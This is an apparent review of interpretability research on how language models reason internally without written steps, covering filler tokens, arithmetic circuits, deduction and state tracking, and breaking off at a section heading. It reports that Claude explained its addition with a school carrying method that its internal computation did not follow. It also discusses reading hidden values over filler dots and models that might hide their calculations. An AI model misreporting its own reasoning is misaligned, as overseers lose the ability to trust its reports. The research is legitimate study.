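A deep model may use only some of its layers to compute intermediate results. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B while it processed school mathematics problems, and measured how much the later layers' contributions changed. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed much of the later computation. Skipping one in the second half affected the next token but had almost no effect on the tokens after it. They conclude that the second half mainly refines the choice of the next token and doesn't compute results for reuse.

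To test whether harder questions use more layers, they calculated a depth score:

d = Σ l·e_l / Σ e_l

where l is a layer's number and e_l measures how strongly skipping that layer affects the processing of later tokens. The score rises if the later layers matter more. It stayed about the same as questions from MQuAKE needed more hops, and as problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, became more difficult. Experiments on other Llama and Qwen models supported the main findings.

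For individual prompts, Csordás and colleagues replaced the hidden state of one token at one layer with an uninformative average. If a model solves an arithmetic problem step by step across its layers, replacing the numbers for later steps should still affect the answer at layers where replacing the numbers for earlier steps no longer does. In Llama 3.1 8B, replacing any of the numbers stopped affecting the answer at about the same depth, near the middle of the model.

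These findings can be consistent with the evidence that models look up one fact and then another. In LLaMA 3 70B, Biran and colleagues found that both the bridge entity and the answer appeared, on average, in the first half of the model, so two lookups can take place in order without using the second half.

The depth score is also a crude way to detect composition because it averages over all layers, so a second lookup a few layers after the first might hardly change it. Csordás and colleagues used only 20 random examples for each number of hops or level of difficulty. If the model couldn't solve the longer chains without writing, there was no additional computation to detect.

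The conclusion that the models do not break problems into subproblems is therefore too general. The swap of "Texas" for "California" and the arithmetic example from Opus 4.5 show that some models solve subproblems and combine the results on some questions. The flat depth scores suggest that Llama and Qwen don't routinely use more layers on harder questions.

A model with more layers also doesn't automatically carry out more steps. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the shallower 1.5B model. The best predictions came from layers at the same relative depth, as if the larger model had spread the same computation over more layers. The transformer design doesn't require this, because small models they trained from scratch on mathematics used more layers for later steps. Fine-tuning Llama on the same kind of problem mostly failed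 to produce that pattern.

### Dots that improve the answer

Putting filler tokens, such as dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, between the question and the answer also gives a model more computation. The model runs all its layers over each filler token, but these tokens contain no written reasoning. Researchers found no benefit for commercial models in 2023, but many later models do better with filler.

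Counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on the January 2026 questions that pass through a number, from 46 to 60 per cent on two-hop questions and from 18 to 34 per cent on three-hop questions. Claude Opus 4 improved from 17 to 31 per cent on two-hop questions, but only from 5 to 7 per cent on three-hop questions.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, found smaller gains on fairly easy competition mathematics. Opus 4.5's score rose from 45 to 51 per cent with counting as filler. Dots, meaningless Latin text and repeating the problem worked about as well. Repeating the problem helped weaker models more reliably than filler did. Filler did not clearly help GPT-4.1, and very long filler often made results worse.

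Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, whose hidden states they could inspect. Each of their four tasks has intermediate values that are easy to check:

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a number to one fact | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Add two facts | Atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
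| Find a letter in a name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve linked equations | ab = 51, da = 2ab − 21, find 3da − 79 | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Filler didn't help when it came before the question, and scrambled sequences of numbers or letters helped less than ordered ones. Filler also doesn't help every large model on every task, since Qwen 3 480B improved slightly on the letter task but not on addition.

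### Reading the values over the dots

In these models, the dots relay information from the question to the answer position. At layer 40 of DeepSeek V3, the answer position normally gives about 16 per cent of its attention to the question. With 100 dots, that falls to 3 or 4 per cent, while 18 per cent goes to the dots, which in turn attend to the question.

Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens at every dot. When DeepSeek V3 added two facts correctly, the first number appeared over the early dots, the second over later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. Usually, when the answer was wrong, both numbers still appeared but the sum did not, meaning the model had retrieved the facts but failed to add them.

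To check that the answer depends on this information, the researchers paired questions that had the same number to add but different facts, such as the ages at which two people died. They copied the key-value cache at the dots, which is the stored data that later positions read through attention, from the first question's run into the second's. In the second run, the first question's answer then rose from about 96th place to 11th among the possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13 per cent of cases.

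For the linked equations, the transplant changed the answer in 35 per cent of cases but produced the other question's answer in only 6 per cent, so most of the changes disrupted the original calculation without completing the other question's. Even so, the rise in rank is hard to explain unless the dots hold values from a particular question.

The choice of dots to transplant also matters. Brauer and colleagues used pairs of questions that shared one fact and differed in the other. Transplanting only the 12 positions where the lens tended to show the differing number produced 93 per cent of the rise in rank that came from transplanting all the dots. Transplanting the other 41 positions had little effect.

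They then tried to recover the hidden values without knowing what to look for. Their method collects logit-lens readings from the upper half of the layers at all the dots and subtracts each token's average over many questions, which removes tokens that always score highly. A second language model receives the 50 strongest remaining tokens, but not the question or the answer, and guesses what the first model was calculating. With the best second model, the right values were among the top two guesses in 82 to 94 per cent of cases, depending on the task and the first model.

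The judge does more than read the values off the list. When DeepSeek V3 added two facts, the two numbers were the top two numerical tokens in only 35 per cent of cases, but the judge named both in 82 per cent. After Brauer and colleagues replaced the two numbers in the list with random ones, the judge's accuracy fell to 39 per cent. It could presumably still infer some numbers from other tokens, such as the names of elements. On the equations, which offer no such context, the readings alone gave the middle value in 82 per cent of cases, and the judge added almost nothing.

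All these rates cover only questions that the models answered correctly, on tasks whose hidden values are numbers or names. A plan or a probability distribution might be harder to read, and a model trained to hide its calculations might not form readable tokens.

### More width, and perhaps no more depth

Extra positions let a model do more work in parallel. Attention heads and MLPs run separately at each filler dot, so the model can retrieve tungsten's atomic number, 74, at one dot and carbon's, 6, at another. It then only has to add them at the answer position. Without filler, the model has to do the same work at fewer positions, so more values have to fit in the same hidden states.

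But the dots are fixed in advance, so they can't carry a result back to the bottom layer the way a written "74" would. Filler doesn't lengthen the longest chain of operations, apart from the small log₂ S term in the formula for depth.

The equations seem to conflict with this account, since each value depends on the one before and filler still nearly doubled accuracy. With the logit lens, values like 51, 102, 81 and 243 appear over the dots, in the same order of depth as when the model answers without filler. This suggests that the model does not use the extra width to shorten the chain, which it could do in the example from the table by substituting the second equation into the question to get 6ab − 142 before using the value of ab. Brauer and colleagues compare the result to an ordinary forward pass spread over more positions. Filler may therefore make each step more reliable without making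 room for more steps.

The results on four-hop questions in the January 2026 set fit this explanation, since filler didn't lift any model clearly above chance. They don't prove it, because errors also accumulate over a longer chain. A model that gets each lookup right 60 per cent of the time would get four in a row right only 13 per cent of the time, even with unlimited depth.

### Measuring the limit in human time

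Hop counts are of little use for problems that don't divide neatly into facts. A no-CoT time horizon instead measures how long a person would need for problems that a model solves half the time without written reasoning. Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 estimate how long each competition problem would take a strong high-school competitor. When each problem was repeated five times in the prompt, Opus 4.5 solved about half of those it had rated at three to four minutes. Repeating the problem lengthened the horizon by a factor of about 1.3 for models able to use the repeats.

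In *Think Fast* (June 2026), Gould, Ward and colleagues estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about three minutes and found that the figure had doubled in roughly a year. They found no overall gain from filler. The gains found elsewhere came largely from arithmetic and combining facts, so they could be real on those tasks but disappear in an average over a broader set.

The time a person takes to solve a problem doesn't determine how many layers a model needs. One problem in Greenblatt's three-to-four-minute range asks in how many ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. A person may need time to find the method, but the calculation is only 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105. A model that recognises the pattern can answer in a few steps. Opus 4.5 answered this problem correctly.

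A model also doesn't need more layers to do more steps without writing. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, found that models reason better without writing when their initial training makes them better at predicting text. Such training might let a model retrieve a fact in fewer layers, or in more places, and so fit more steps into the same number of layers. The study also found that some changes in architecture help.

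Both causes could explain why GPT-6 Astra sometimes answered correctly even when the question identified Belgrade through a chain of other facts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues point out that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models.

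## Mental arithmetic and the model's account of it

A model can use fewer layers by working on separate parts of a problem at the same time, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does when it adds two numbers. Given "calc: 36+59=", it answers 95 in one forward pass. Lindsey and colleagues drew an attribution graph for this answer and found that the model splits the calculation into parallel paths.

One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for numbers near 36 and numbers near 60 activate a feature for adding such numbers, which activates a feature for sums near 92. Another path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which leads to sums ending in 5. Lindsey and colleagues call these pair features lookup-table features, because they work like entries in a memorised addition table. Together, the paths promote 95, the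 number near 92 that ends in 5. The model doesn't need a separate step to carry the 1, because the estimate of the whole sum already includes it.

The lookup step is necessary because of how a feature combines its inputs. It adds them up and becomes active only if the total is positive. Suppose a single feature read the two last digits, a and b, and had to detect when they add up to 5. Each digit contributes to the total f(a, b) separately, so

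f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must also be positive. This means the feature also responds to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model can avoid this by first detecting particular pairs and then activating "the sum ends in 5" from any pair whose sum ends in 5.

When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the last-digit path weakened while the size estimate hardly changed, and the model answered 98. The last digit would be 8 if the model had added 9 to itself. But suppressing the 9 gave 91, not the 92 we would expect by the same reasoning, so the match may be a coincidence.

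The "6 + 9" feature also works outside arithmetic problems. In a list of references, the model has to give the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the answer is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "6 + 9" feature with the "9 + 9" feature, the model predicted 1998.

### How the model says it did it

In another conversation, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for 36 + 59 and then asked how it got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but the graph for "95" in this conversation contained the same kinds of features as before.

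Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model's explanation differs from its calculation because it learns the two in different ways. It learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, which mostly describe the method taught in school. Training also adjusts the model's weights until its answers are right, by whatever internal method works, and that method need not match the one it describes.

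The model's explanation is partly right, since it does look up 6 + 9. It might also perform a carrying step that the graph doesn't show, because the graph leaves out part of the computation. But the explanation omits the size estimate, which the answer depends on heavily.

### Neurons with simple rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already found similar parts in four open models, the largest being Llama 3 70B. They studied individual neurons in the MLPs. A "heuristic neuron", as they call it, responds to a simple numerical pattern, and many such neurons directly make the matching answers more likely. For 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama 3 8B is strongly active because the result lies between 150 and 180. Others respond to an even number or to results with a certain remainder.

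Let a_n be the activity of neuron n, v_n the vector it adds to the residual stream when active, and u_r the unembedding vector of a possible answer r. Leaving out rescaling, the neurons together add

Σ a_n (v_n · u_r)

to the score of r. Suppose that three neurons are active for 226 − 68, one for results from 150 to 180, one for results from 140 to 165 and one for results ending in 8. All three promote 158, and no other number gets support from more than two. The model can therefore choose the right answer even though none of these neurons identifies it alone.

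Nikankin and colleagues kept about 200 neurons per layer (1.5 per cent) in the upper half of Llama 3 8B and replaced the others with averages, and the model retained most of its arithmetic performance. They matched 91 per cent of the neurons they kept to at least one pattern. A match required only about 60 per cent of the inputs to overlap, so the labels are approximate.

They then switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95 per cent, and by less on other problems. Most answers stayed correct, presumably because other neurons still supported them. In a second experiment, they switched off neurons from several of the patterns that fit a given problem. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, while switching off the same number of randomly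 chosen heuristic neurons reduced it much less.

When Llama 3 8B got a problem wrong, more neurons on average had patterns that matched the problem than when it got one right, so its mistakes did not come from having too few heuristics. However, the neurons' combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker on the problems it got wrong. Some neurons also stay inactive on problems that fit their pattern.

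Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether the same neurons work when a problem appears in symbols, in words or as Python code. The format strongly affects small models' accuracy. Llama 3.2 1B solved 21 per cent of multiplications in symbols and 73 per cent in code. When the 8B model got a problem wrong in symbols but right in another format, they copied the activity of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the correct run into the incorrect one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of these errors in addition and subtraction.

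Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from the wrong activity in a shared circuit. The repair is weaker evidence for this than it seems from the percentage, because copying the activity of neurons that help write the answer may just copy the answer itself.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They found that the hidden state for a number a is close to a fixed matrix C times a list of nine values:

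h(a) ≈ C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The first value grows steadily with the number. Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle, and that position repeats every T numbers. On the circle for T = 10, for example, 6, 36 and 96 share a position. Combining a steady rise with a circle makes a helix, and this shape has four circles.

The model could add two numbers by adding their angles, a method known as the Clock algorithm. Take 36 + 59. On the circle for T = 10, 36 is at six tenths of a turn and 59 is at nine tenths. These add up to one and a half turns, which ends at 5. On the circle for T = 100, the sum is at 95 hundredths of a turn.

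To test whether GPT-J, an older open model, uses this helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a patching experiment that replaced the hidden state for a number with a nine-value helix approximation. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's score by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the full hidden state and 6.1 for a standard compression to nine values. The helix approximation did worse than the standard compression on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5.

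They also traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last position, MLPs 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. The missing piece is how the MLPs build it. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that they use identities like

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

but could not find this calculation in the model.

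The helix and the heuristics are largely compatible. Both studies use GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with closely related Llama models. A neuron for sums ending in 5 can be described as responding to one position on the helix's circle for T = 10. The helix describes the neuron's input, while the heuristic describes which answers it promotes.

The two explanations differ on how the MLPs produce the helix for the sum, a step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find. If the MLPs rotate the helices, as in the Clock method, one operation covers all pairs of numbers. If they use lookup entries like "6 + 9", the same helix could come from many separate rules. A model might also use both. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock may be one method among several, and the helix for the sum had less influence in Llama than in the other two models.

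### Digits and carries

*Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) found more structure than the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests. The researchers identified separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds, even in Llama models that treat a three-digit number as one token. In one example, they took a model calculating 347 + 231 = 578 and copied in the activity of the units neurons from a run on 261 + 512 = 773, which changed the answer to 573.

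Such swaps changed the intended digit and no others in 33 to 69 per cent of additions in Llama 3 8B, depending on the digit, compared with 15 to 34 per cent in the 70B model. The larger model may have more backup routes, or the method may have missed some of its digit neurons. The 2026 studies by Naganna and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues don't show which explanation is right, because they used models with at most 8 billion parameters.

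These swaps involved no carrying. When Baeumel and colleagues copied in units that should carry a 1, the units digit tended to change without the tens digit going up, so the model must work out carries elsewhere.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, suggest how Qwen3-4B does this when it adds three 10-digit numbers. It writes the sum from left to right, so it needs each carry before it has written the digits that produce it. They define a carry potential,

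Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + …

where r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the columns to the right add up to 14 and 11, so Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the correct carry of 1.

Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates Φ with some noise and then rounds down. If so, mistakes should be most common when Φ is close to a whole number, because a true value of 1.98 could be estimated as 2.01, which makes the digit one too high. The model's errors followed this pattern.

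### Chains of sums

In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on multi-step problems like "a=6+2, b=a−3, c=4+b, c?". They used arithmetic modulo 23, which keeps only the remainder after division by 23, so that every number fits in one token.

When the training problems always listed the steps in order, the model learned to solve them one step at a time. It correctly answered every problem of up to five steps and nearly 90 per cent of seven-step problems, which were longer than any it had trained on. To test this further, Lin and colleagues patched in hidden states from problems with different numbers. If the new numbers left the result of the second step unchanged, the patches had little effect from the third step onwards. Later steps evidently used that result rather than the original numbers.

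A model trained on shuffled steps instead seemed to learn a shortcut. In the example, it can skip the values of a and b and calculate 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9. This works as long as each variable is added. If the second step is b = 3 − a, the signs of both numbers in a have to change, and stringing the numbers together gives the wrong answer. Accuracy depended heavily on how many variables the problem subtracted, even with the steps in order:

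| Steps | None subtracted | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 83% | 35% |
| 4 | 100% | 33% | 8% |
| 5 | 92% | 20% | 4% |

The model trained on ordered steps did about equally well however many variables a problem subtracted, which suggests that subtracting a variable isn't harder in itself. The model's success is still limited, because each variable in its training problems came from the step just before and it never had to search for one.

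Lin and colleagues found a similar drop in GPT-4o and other large models from 2024 when they answered without written working. GPT-4o's accuracy on three-step problems fell from nearly 100 per cent with no subtracted variables to about 30 per cent with two. It was more accurate on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two.

This is suggestive, but Lin and colleagues did not look inside the large models. GPT-4o might work step by step and still often get "3 − a" wrong because it has seen more expressions like "a − 3". The results also don't show that large models always take the shortcut. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "(4 + 5) * 3", and its graph has features for 4 + 5 that feed into the multiplication. Opus 4.5's intermediate results for "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7" appeared one after another. Adding up the numbers would give the wrong answer to both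 problems, although neither involves subtracting an intermediate result.

### When heuristics amount to an algorithm

*Addition in Four Movements*, a 2025 study of addition across a model's layers, divides earlier research into algorithmic and heuristic accounts. Kantamneni and Tegmark's account is algorithmic. The term "bag of heuristics" comes from Nikankin and colleagues, who contrast it with robust methods such as the column addition children learn.

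Rough rules can combine into an exact method. If a model's estimate of a sum is always off by less than 5 and it always gets the last digit right, it has enough information to find the exact sum. Numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so only one of them can be less than 5 from the estimate. If Claude meets both conditions for all two-digit numbers, its way of adding 36 and 59 should be called an algorithm. "A set of heuristics" is the better description if its estimates are good only for number pairs it has often seen.

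High accuracy doesn't show which of these descriptions is right. Llama 3.1 8B correctly adds 98 per cent of pairs of numbers below 100, but there are only 10,000 such pairs, and a model might learn enough separate rules to cover most of them. Longer numbers make a better test, although a model could fail on them because it runs out of layers, even if it uses an algorithm. A model with separate neurons for each digit could still be using an algorithm, since it may need several copies of the same rule, just as it may need two copies of a fact.

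The pattern of mistakes is more informative. Qwen's errors near whole values of Φ are what we would expect from one general method with limited precision. Heuristic neurons that fail, for no apparent reason, to respond to some problems that fit their heuristic suggest a collection of separate heuristics. The sharp drop in accuracy when variables are subtracted is also evidence against a general method for chained sums, at least in the small model, where the comparison with ordered training makes other explanations less likely.

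Baeumel and colleagues suggest that heuristic neurons may be parts of a larger procedure. In a small sample from Llama 3 8B, they found a neuron for even results in the units group and one for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds group. To show that such neurons form an algorithm, researchers would need to describe how the neurons work together and use that description to predict the model's answers, including its mistakes, on numbers not used to find the neurons. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified explanation of how language models do arithmetic as an open problem.

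## Drawing conclusions and tracking values from the prompt

A model can add 36 and 59 using rules it learned in training. But if a prompt includes the statements that a key is in the red box and the red box is in the attic, the model has to find and combine them as it reads to work out where the key is. It also has to combine information from the prompt to keep track of objects that change places or to follow a short computer program.

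### Climbing a tree from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer model to find paths through trees. A tree is a set of points, called nodes, in which every node except the root has exactly one parent. The prompt lists the connections between nodes, then names a goal and the root, and the model writes the path from the root to the goal. The model found the whole path for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new 16-node trees.

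Suppose the connections are A→B, A→C, C→D, C→E and E→F, and the goal is to get from A to F. The model can't tell from A→B and A→C alone which way to go from A. Starting from F is easier because each node has only one parent. The path back from F goes through E and C to A, so the first step from A must be to C. Computer scientists call this method backward chaining.

The model climbs one connection per layer after the first. In layer 1, attention copies the parent in each connection to the position of the child, so the hidden state over "F" also contains E. In layer 2, an attention head at the end of the prompt attends to the position that holds the goal as a child and copies its parent, E. The head in layer 3 does the same for E and copies C. Since the first layer only prepares the connections, a six-layer model can climb at most five this way.

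Brinkmann and colleagues tested this with causal scrubbing, a strict form of activation patching. If the head in layer 3 only passes on the node two steps above the goal, swapping its output between any two trees with the same node in that position should not affect the model's performance. After these swaps, the model kept nearly all its performance on paths of up to five connections. This is stronger evidence than ordinary patching provides, which can show that a hidden state matters but not exactly what it contributes.

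For longer paths, the model also climbs from other nodes in parallel, using positions whose own content no longer matters, such as commas, much as DeepSeek V3 uses filler dots. If the last position holds the path from the goal up to some node and a comma holds the path from that node further up, the model can join the two. A probe recovered these partial paths quite accurately. Replacing the hidden states at such positions with those from another tree hardly affected short paths but clearly affected the choice of the next step on longer ones.

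When neither method reaches far enough, the last two layers use a heuristic. They favour children of the current node that have children of their own, because a node without children is the wrong choice unless it is the goal.

It remains unclear whether large language models solve such problems in the same way. The small model had separate tokens for a node as parent and as child, which saves it some work, and the analysis covered only prompts that list the connections from the bottom of the tree upwards. A model can also write out intermediate steps instead of using more layers. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies one-layer transformers that solve the task by writing the path from the goal to the root and then reversing it.

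### From guessing to looking up

A model can also chain forwards from the question. Suppose we tell a model that one invented person is the father of a second, who is the father of a third, and ask it for the first person's grandson. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, found that adding one unrelated chain to such prompts halved the probability that Llama2-7B gave to the right answer. It gave about the same probability to the last name in the unrelated chain, as if it were choosing between the two at random.

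To study how a model might come to guess, researchers trained a three-layer transformer on prompts with five chains of statements each. After about 400 training updates, it gave all five final entities roughly equal probability. It had learned to raise an entity's score when the entity appears second in a statement and lower it when the entity appears first. For bridge entities, which link two statements, these changes cancel out. Final entities appear only second, so they keep high scores, but this doesn't identify which one answers the question.

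After about 800 updates, accuracy rose abruptly, and the model eventually answered perfectly. It now used a method that Guo and colleagues call sequential query. The first layer copies the first item of each statement to the position of the second, as in the tree model. In the second layer, the model looks up, at the last position, the bridge entity stored with the person in the question. In the third layer, it uses the bridge entity to look up the answer there. With this method, a chain of k hops would take k + 1 layers. Theorists had described a method that needs fewer layers for long chains, but the model didn't learn it.

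Guo and colleagues conclude that Llama2-7B had stopped at the guessing stage. They predicted that fine-tuning it with one unrelated chain per prompt would teach it the general method and so let it ignore several chains. After training on 1,000 such prompts, it did well even with four unrelated chains. This supports their account, but they inferred Llama's mechanisms from its answers rather than tracing them through its attention heads.

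Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B also struggled with unrelated chains, but the best open models in the *ImplicitHop* tests did not.

### Rules, facts and a decision

*A Implies B* (2024) provides more direct evidence from pretrained models. It studies Mistral-7B and two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters. A typical prompt contains two rules, "K or L implies M" and "N implies P", and the facts that K is true, L is false and N is true. The task is to find the truth value of M. After seeing a few solved examples, the models write a short proof, which here should begin "K is true".

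The researchers studied the forward pass that produces the word "K", because the model has to find both the right rule and the right fact before it can write it. In Gemma 2 9B, 13 attention heads between layers 19 and 30 do most of this work, in four groups:

1. Rule-locating heads, at the word "M" in the question, attend to the rule that ends in M.
2. Rule-moving heads carry information about that rule to the end of the prompt.
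3. Fact-processing heads use it to attend to the relevant facts, mainly "K is true".
4. Decision heads attend to "K", the word with which the proof should start.

To find the heads, the researchers changed the question from M to P, so that the proof should begin with N. They then copied the output of one head at a time from this run into the original run. Copying the heads that matter shifted the model's answer from "K" towards "N".

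They also designed tests for particular groups of heads. To test the rule-locating heads, they swapped the order of the two rules, which doesn't change the right answer. They then copied only the keys over the rules from that run. Keys are vectors that help determine where a head attends. Copying them affected the answer most in the rule-locating heads, as expected if those heads search for a rule.

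Finally, they let only the 13 heads work normally and fixed all the others at their values from the run about P. The model's preference for "K" over "N" was still 94 per cent as strong as usual. Without the fact-processing heads, it fell to 17 per cent, and without any of the other groups, the model preferred "N".

The two smaller models reuse some of these heads when they cite the rule later in the proof. The largest model also has heads that attend to "and" and "or", and some of its fact-processing heads influence the output without going through the decision heads.

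These circuits apply a single rule, and the researchers did not test whether the same heads handle longer chains of rules. Gemma 2 9B wrote correct proofs for only about 83 per cent of the "or" problems and Mistral for 70 per cent, while the largest model reached 86 per cent on a mix of "and" and "or".

The pretrained models did little of this work before they reached the question. Three-layer models that the researchers trained on the same problems computed part of the answer early and mixed the steps together, though their accuracy was nearly perfect. A small model trained on one task can therefore be a poor guide to how a large pretrained model solves it.

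### Syllogisms and beliefs

An even simpler deduction is the syllogism "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", which a model should complete with "C". In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) looked for the mechanism behind this completion in GPT-2 Medium, a pretrained model with 345 million parameters. They counted an answer as correct if the model preferred C to B, which it did in 67 per cent of cases.

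The model at first tends to give the wrong answer, "B", because some attention heads match "all A are" to its earlier occurrence and copy the word that followed it. Other heads detect that B occurs in both premises, and a head in layer 11 uses this to suppress B. Later heads then copy C to the end of the prompt. When Kim and colleagues kept only the heads in this circuit and replaced the output of all others with averages, the model did as well as before. Removing the circuit's heads made its performance worse.

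Kim and colleagues call this error correction and say it differs from how a human expert applies a rule of logic. It also resembles the guessing stage of Guo and colleagues' small model, which ruled out bridge entities because they appeared twice. With only one chain in the prompt, ruling out the repeated term is enough to find the answer. The experiments therefore don't show that GPT-2 could pick the right conclusion if the prompt also contained an unrelated syllogism.

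The circuit doesn't cover all of logic either. Kim and colleagues tested 15 valid forms of syllogism. The circuit was necessary and sufficient for all four forms on which the model scored at least 60 per cent, and none of those four contains a negative statement. The model scored below 10 per cent on some forms with negatives.

The validity of a syllogism doesn't depend on what its terms mean, so replacing letters with words shouldn't change a model's answer. Kim and colleagues tested models on syllogisms with letters, with true premises such as "All humans are mortal", and with false premises such as "All people are blond". Llama 3.2 1B scored 100, 81 and 70 per cent respectively, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 100, 99 and 90 per cent. But Pythia 1B did better with false premises than with true ones (43 against 31 per cent), so the truth of the premises doesn't affect every model in the same way.

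In GPT-2, the circuit was necessary for both true and false premises, but sufficient only for true ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to heads outside the circuit that encode beliefs about the world and contaminate the reasoning. But if those heads only interfered, removing them should improve the answers. The result shows that GPT-2 relies on other heads when the premises are false, but it doesn't show what those heads do.

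A second test is better evidence of interference. In a syllogism about why all men are mortal, replacing "men" with another word shouldn't affect whether the model prefers "mortal" to "humans". Such replacements made no difference on average when the syllogisms used letters, but they weakened the preference for the right answer when the syllogisms used words, although the effect varied a lot between examples.

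### Three books and a series of swaps

The facts in these prompts stay fixed. When facts change, a model has to work out the current state from everything that has happened so far. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied this in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, using lists of rearrangements of three or five objects. They trained or fine-tuned Pythia and GPT-2 models to give the order of the objects after each rearrangement in a list of 100.

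Take a red, a green and a blue book on a shelf, in the order RGB. Swap the first two, then the last two, then the first two again, then the last two again. One way to find the final order is to follow the books:

RGB → GRB → GBR → BGR → BRG

The faster way, as with the five people exchanging books, is to merge neighbouring swaps first. Swapping the first two and then the last two always moves the first book to the end. The list therefore consists of two such moves, and together they bring the last book to the front, which turns RGB into BRG. Li and colleagues call this the associative algorithm, because it relies on the fact that the grouping of the steps doesn't affect the result. If aₜ is the rearrangement at position t, the hidden state at that position after ℓ rounds represents

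a₍ₜ₋₂^ℓ₊₁₎ … aₜ

or everything from the start of the list if there are fewer than 2^ℓ items. The stretch it covers doubles with each round.

Some models first took a shortcut based on parity, which is whether the number of swaps is even or odd. An even number of swaps can turn RGB only into RGB, GBR or BRG, and an odd number only into GRB, BGR or RBG, so after four swaps a model can rule out half of the six orders. Parity is easy to compute in a few layers because the order of the swaps doesn't matter. These models then used a version of the associative algorithm to choose among the remaining three orders.

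### Telling the methods apart

Li and colleagues worked out what results each method should produce under probing and activation patching. Probing tests whether the current order of the objects can be read from the hidden state at each position. In the patching test, the researchers change the first rearrangement in the list, run the model on the changed list and restore the original hidden states over the first part of the list at one layer. The original answer returns if the restored part still contains the information about the first rearrangement that the later layers need.

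| Method | Positions where a probe can read the order | Part of the list to restore |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | One more per layer | One item longer per layer |
| Associative | Doubles with each layer | Doubles with each layer |
| Parity first | Doubles with each layer, but parity is readable early at every position | Doubles with each layer, but often restores everything except parity |

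In the last row, restoring the earlier positions does not restore the answer's parity, because the final position has already received the parity from the changed list.

The trained models matched either the associative or the parity pattern, for both three and five objects. Li and colleagues found no evidence that any model followed the objects one step at a time. Some early attention heads in the parity models also attended mainly to rearrangements that change the parity, while the associative models had no such heads. Li and colleagues point out that a model using either method must show the matching pattern, but that other methods might produce the same pattern.

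Small differences in training can decide which method a model learns. GPT-2 models were split about evenly between the associative and parity methods. Pythia models usually learned the associative method if they had already been trained on ordinary text, and the parity method if they had not. In some cases, the order of the training examples alone determined which method the model learned.

Both methods work almost perfectly on lists up to about the length used in training, then fail quite suddenly on longer ones. The associative models generally stay accurate on longer lists than the parity models do. When a list is too long for a parity model, the model may still get the parity right but choose the wrong order, so its second stage fails first. These models were all trained on the task, and Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use the same methods to follow events in a story.

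Most stories and programs are also less demanding. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) ranks state-tracking tasks by how values can change. In the easiest class, a value never changes after it first appears, so the model only has to retrieve it. In the next class, a new value can replace an old one without depending on it. Rearrangements are harder because each result depends on the previous order.

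### Following a variable through a program

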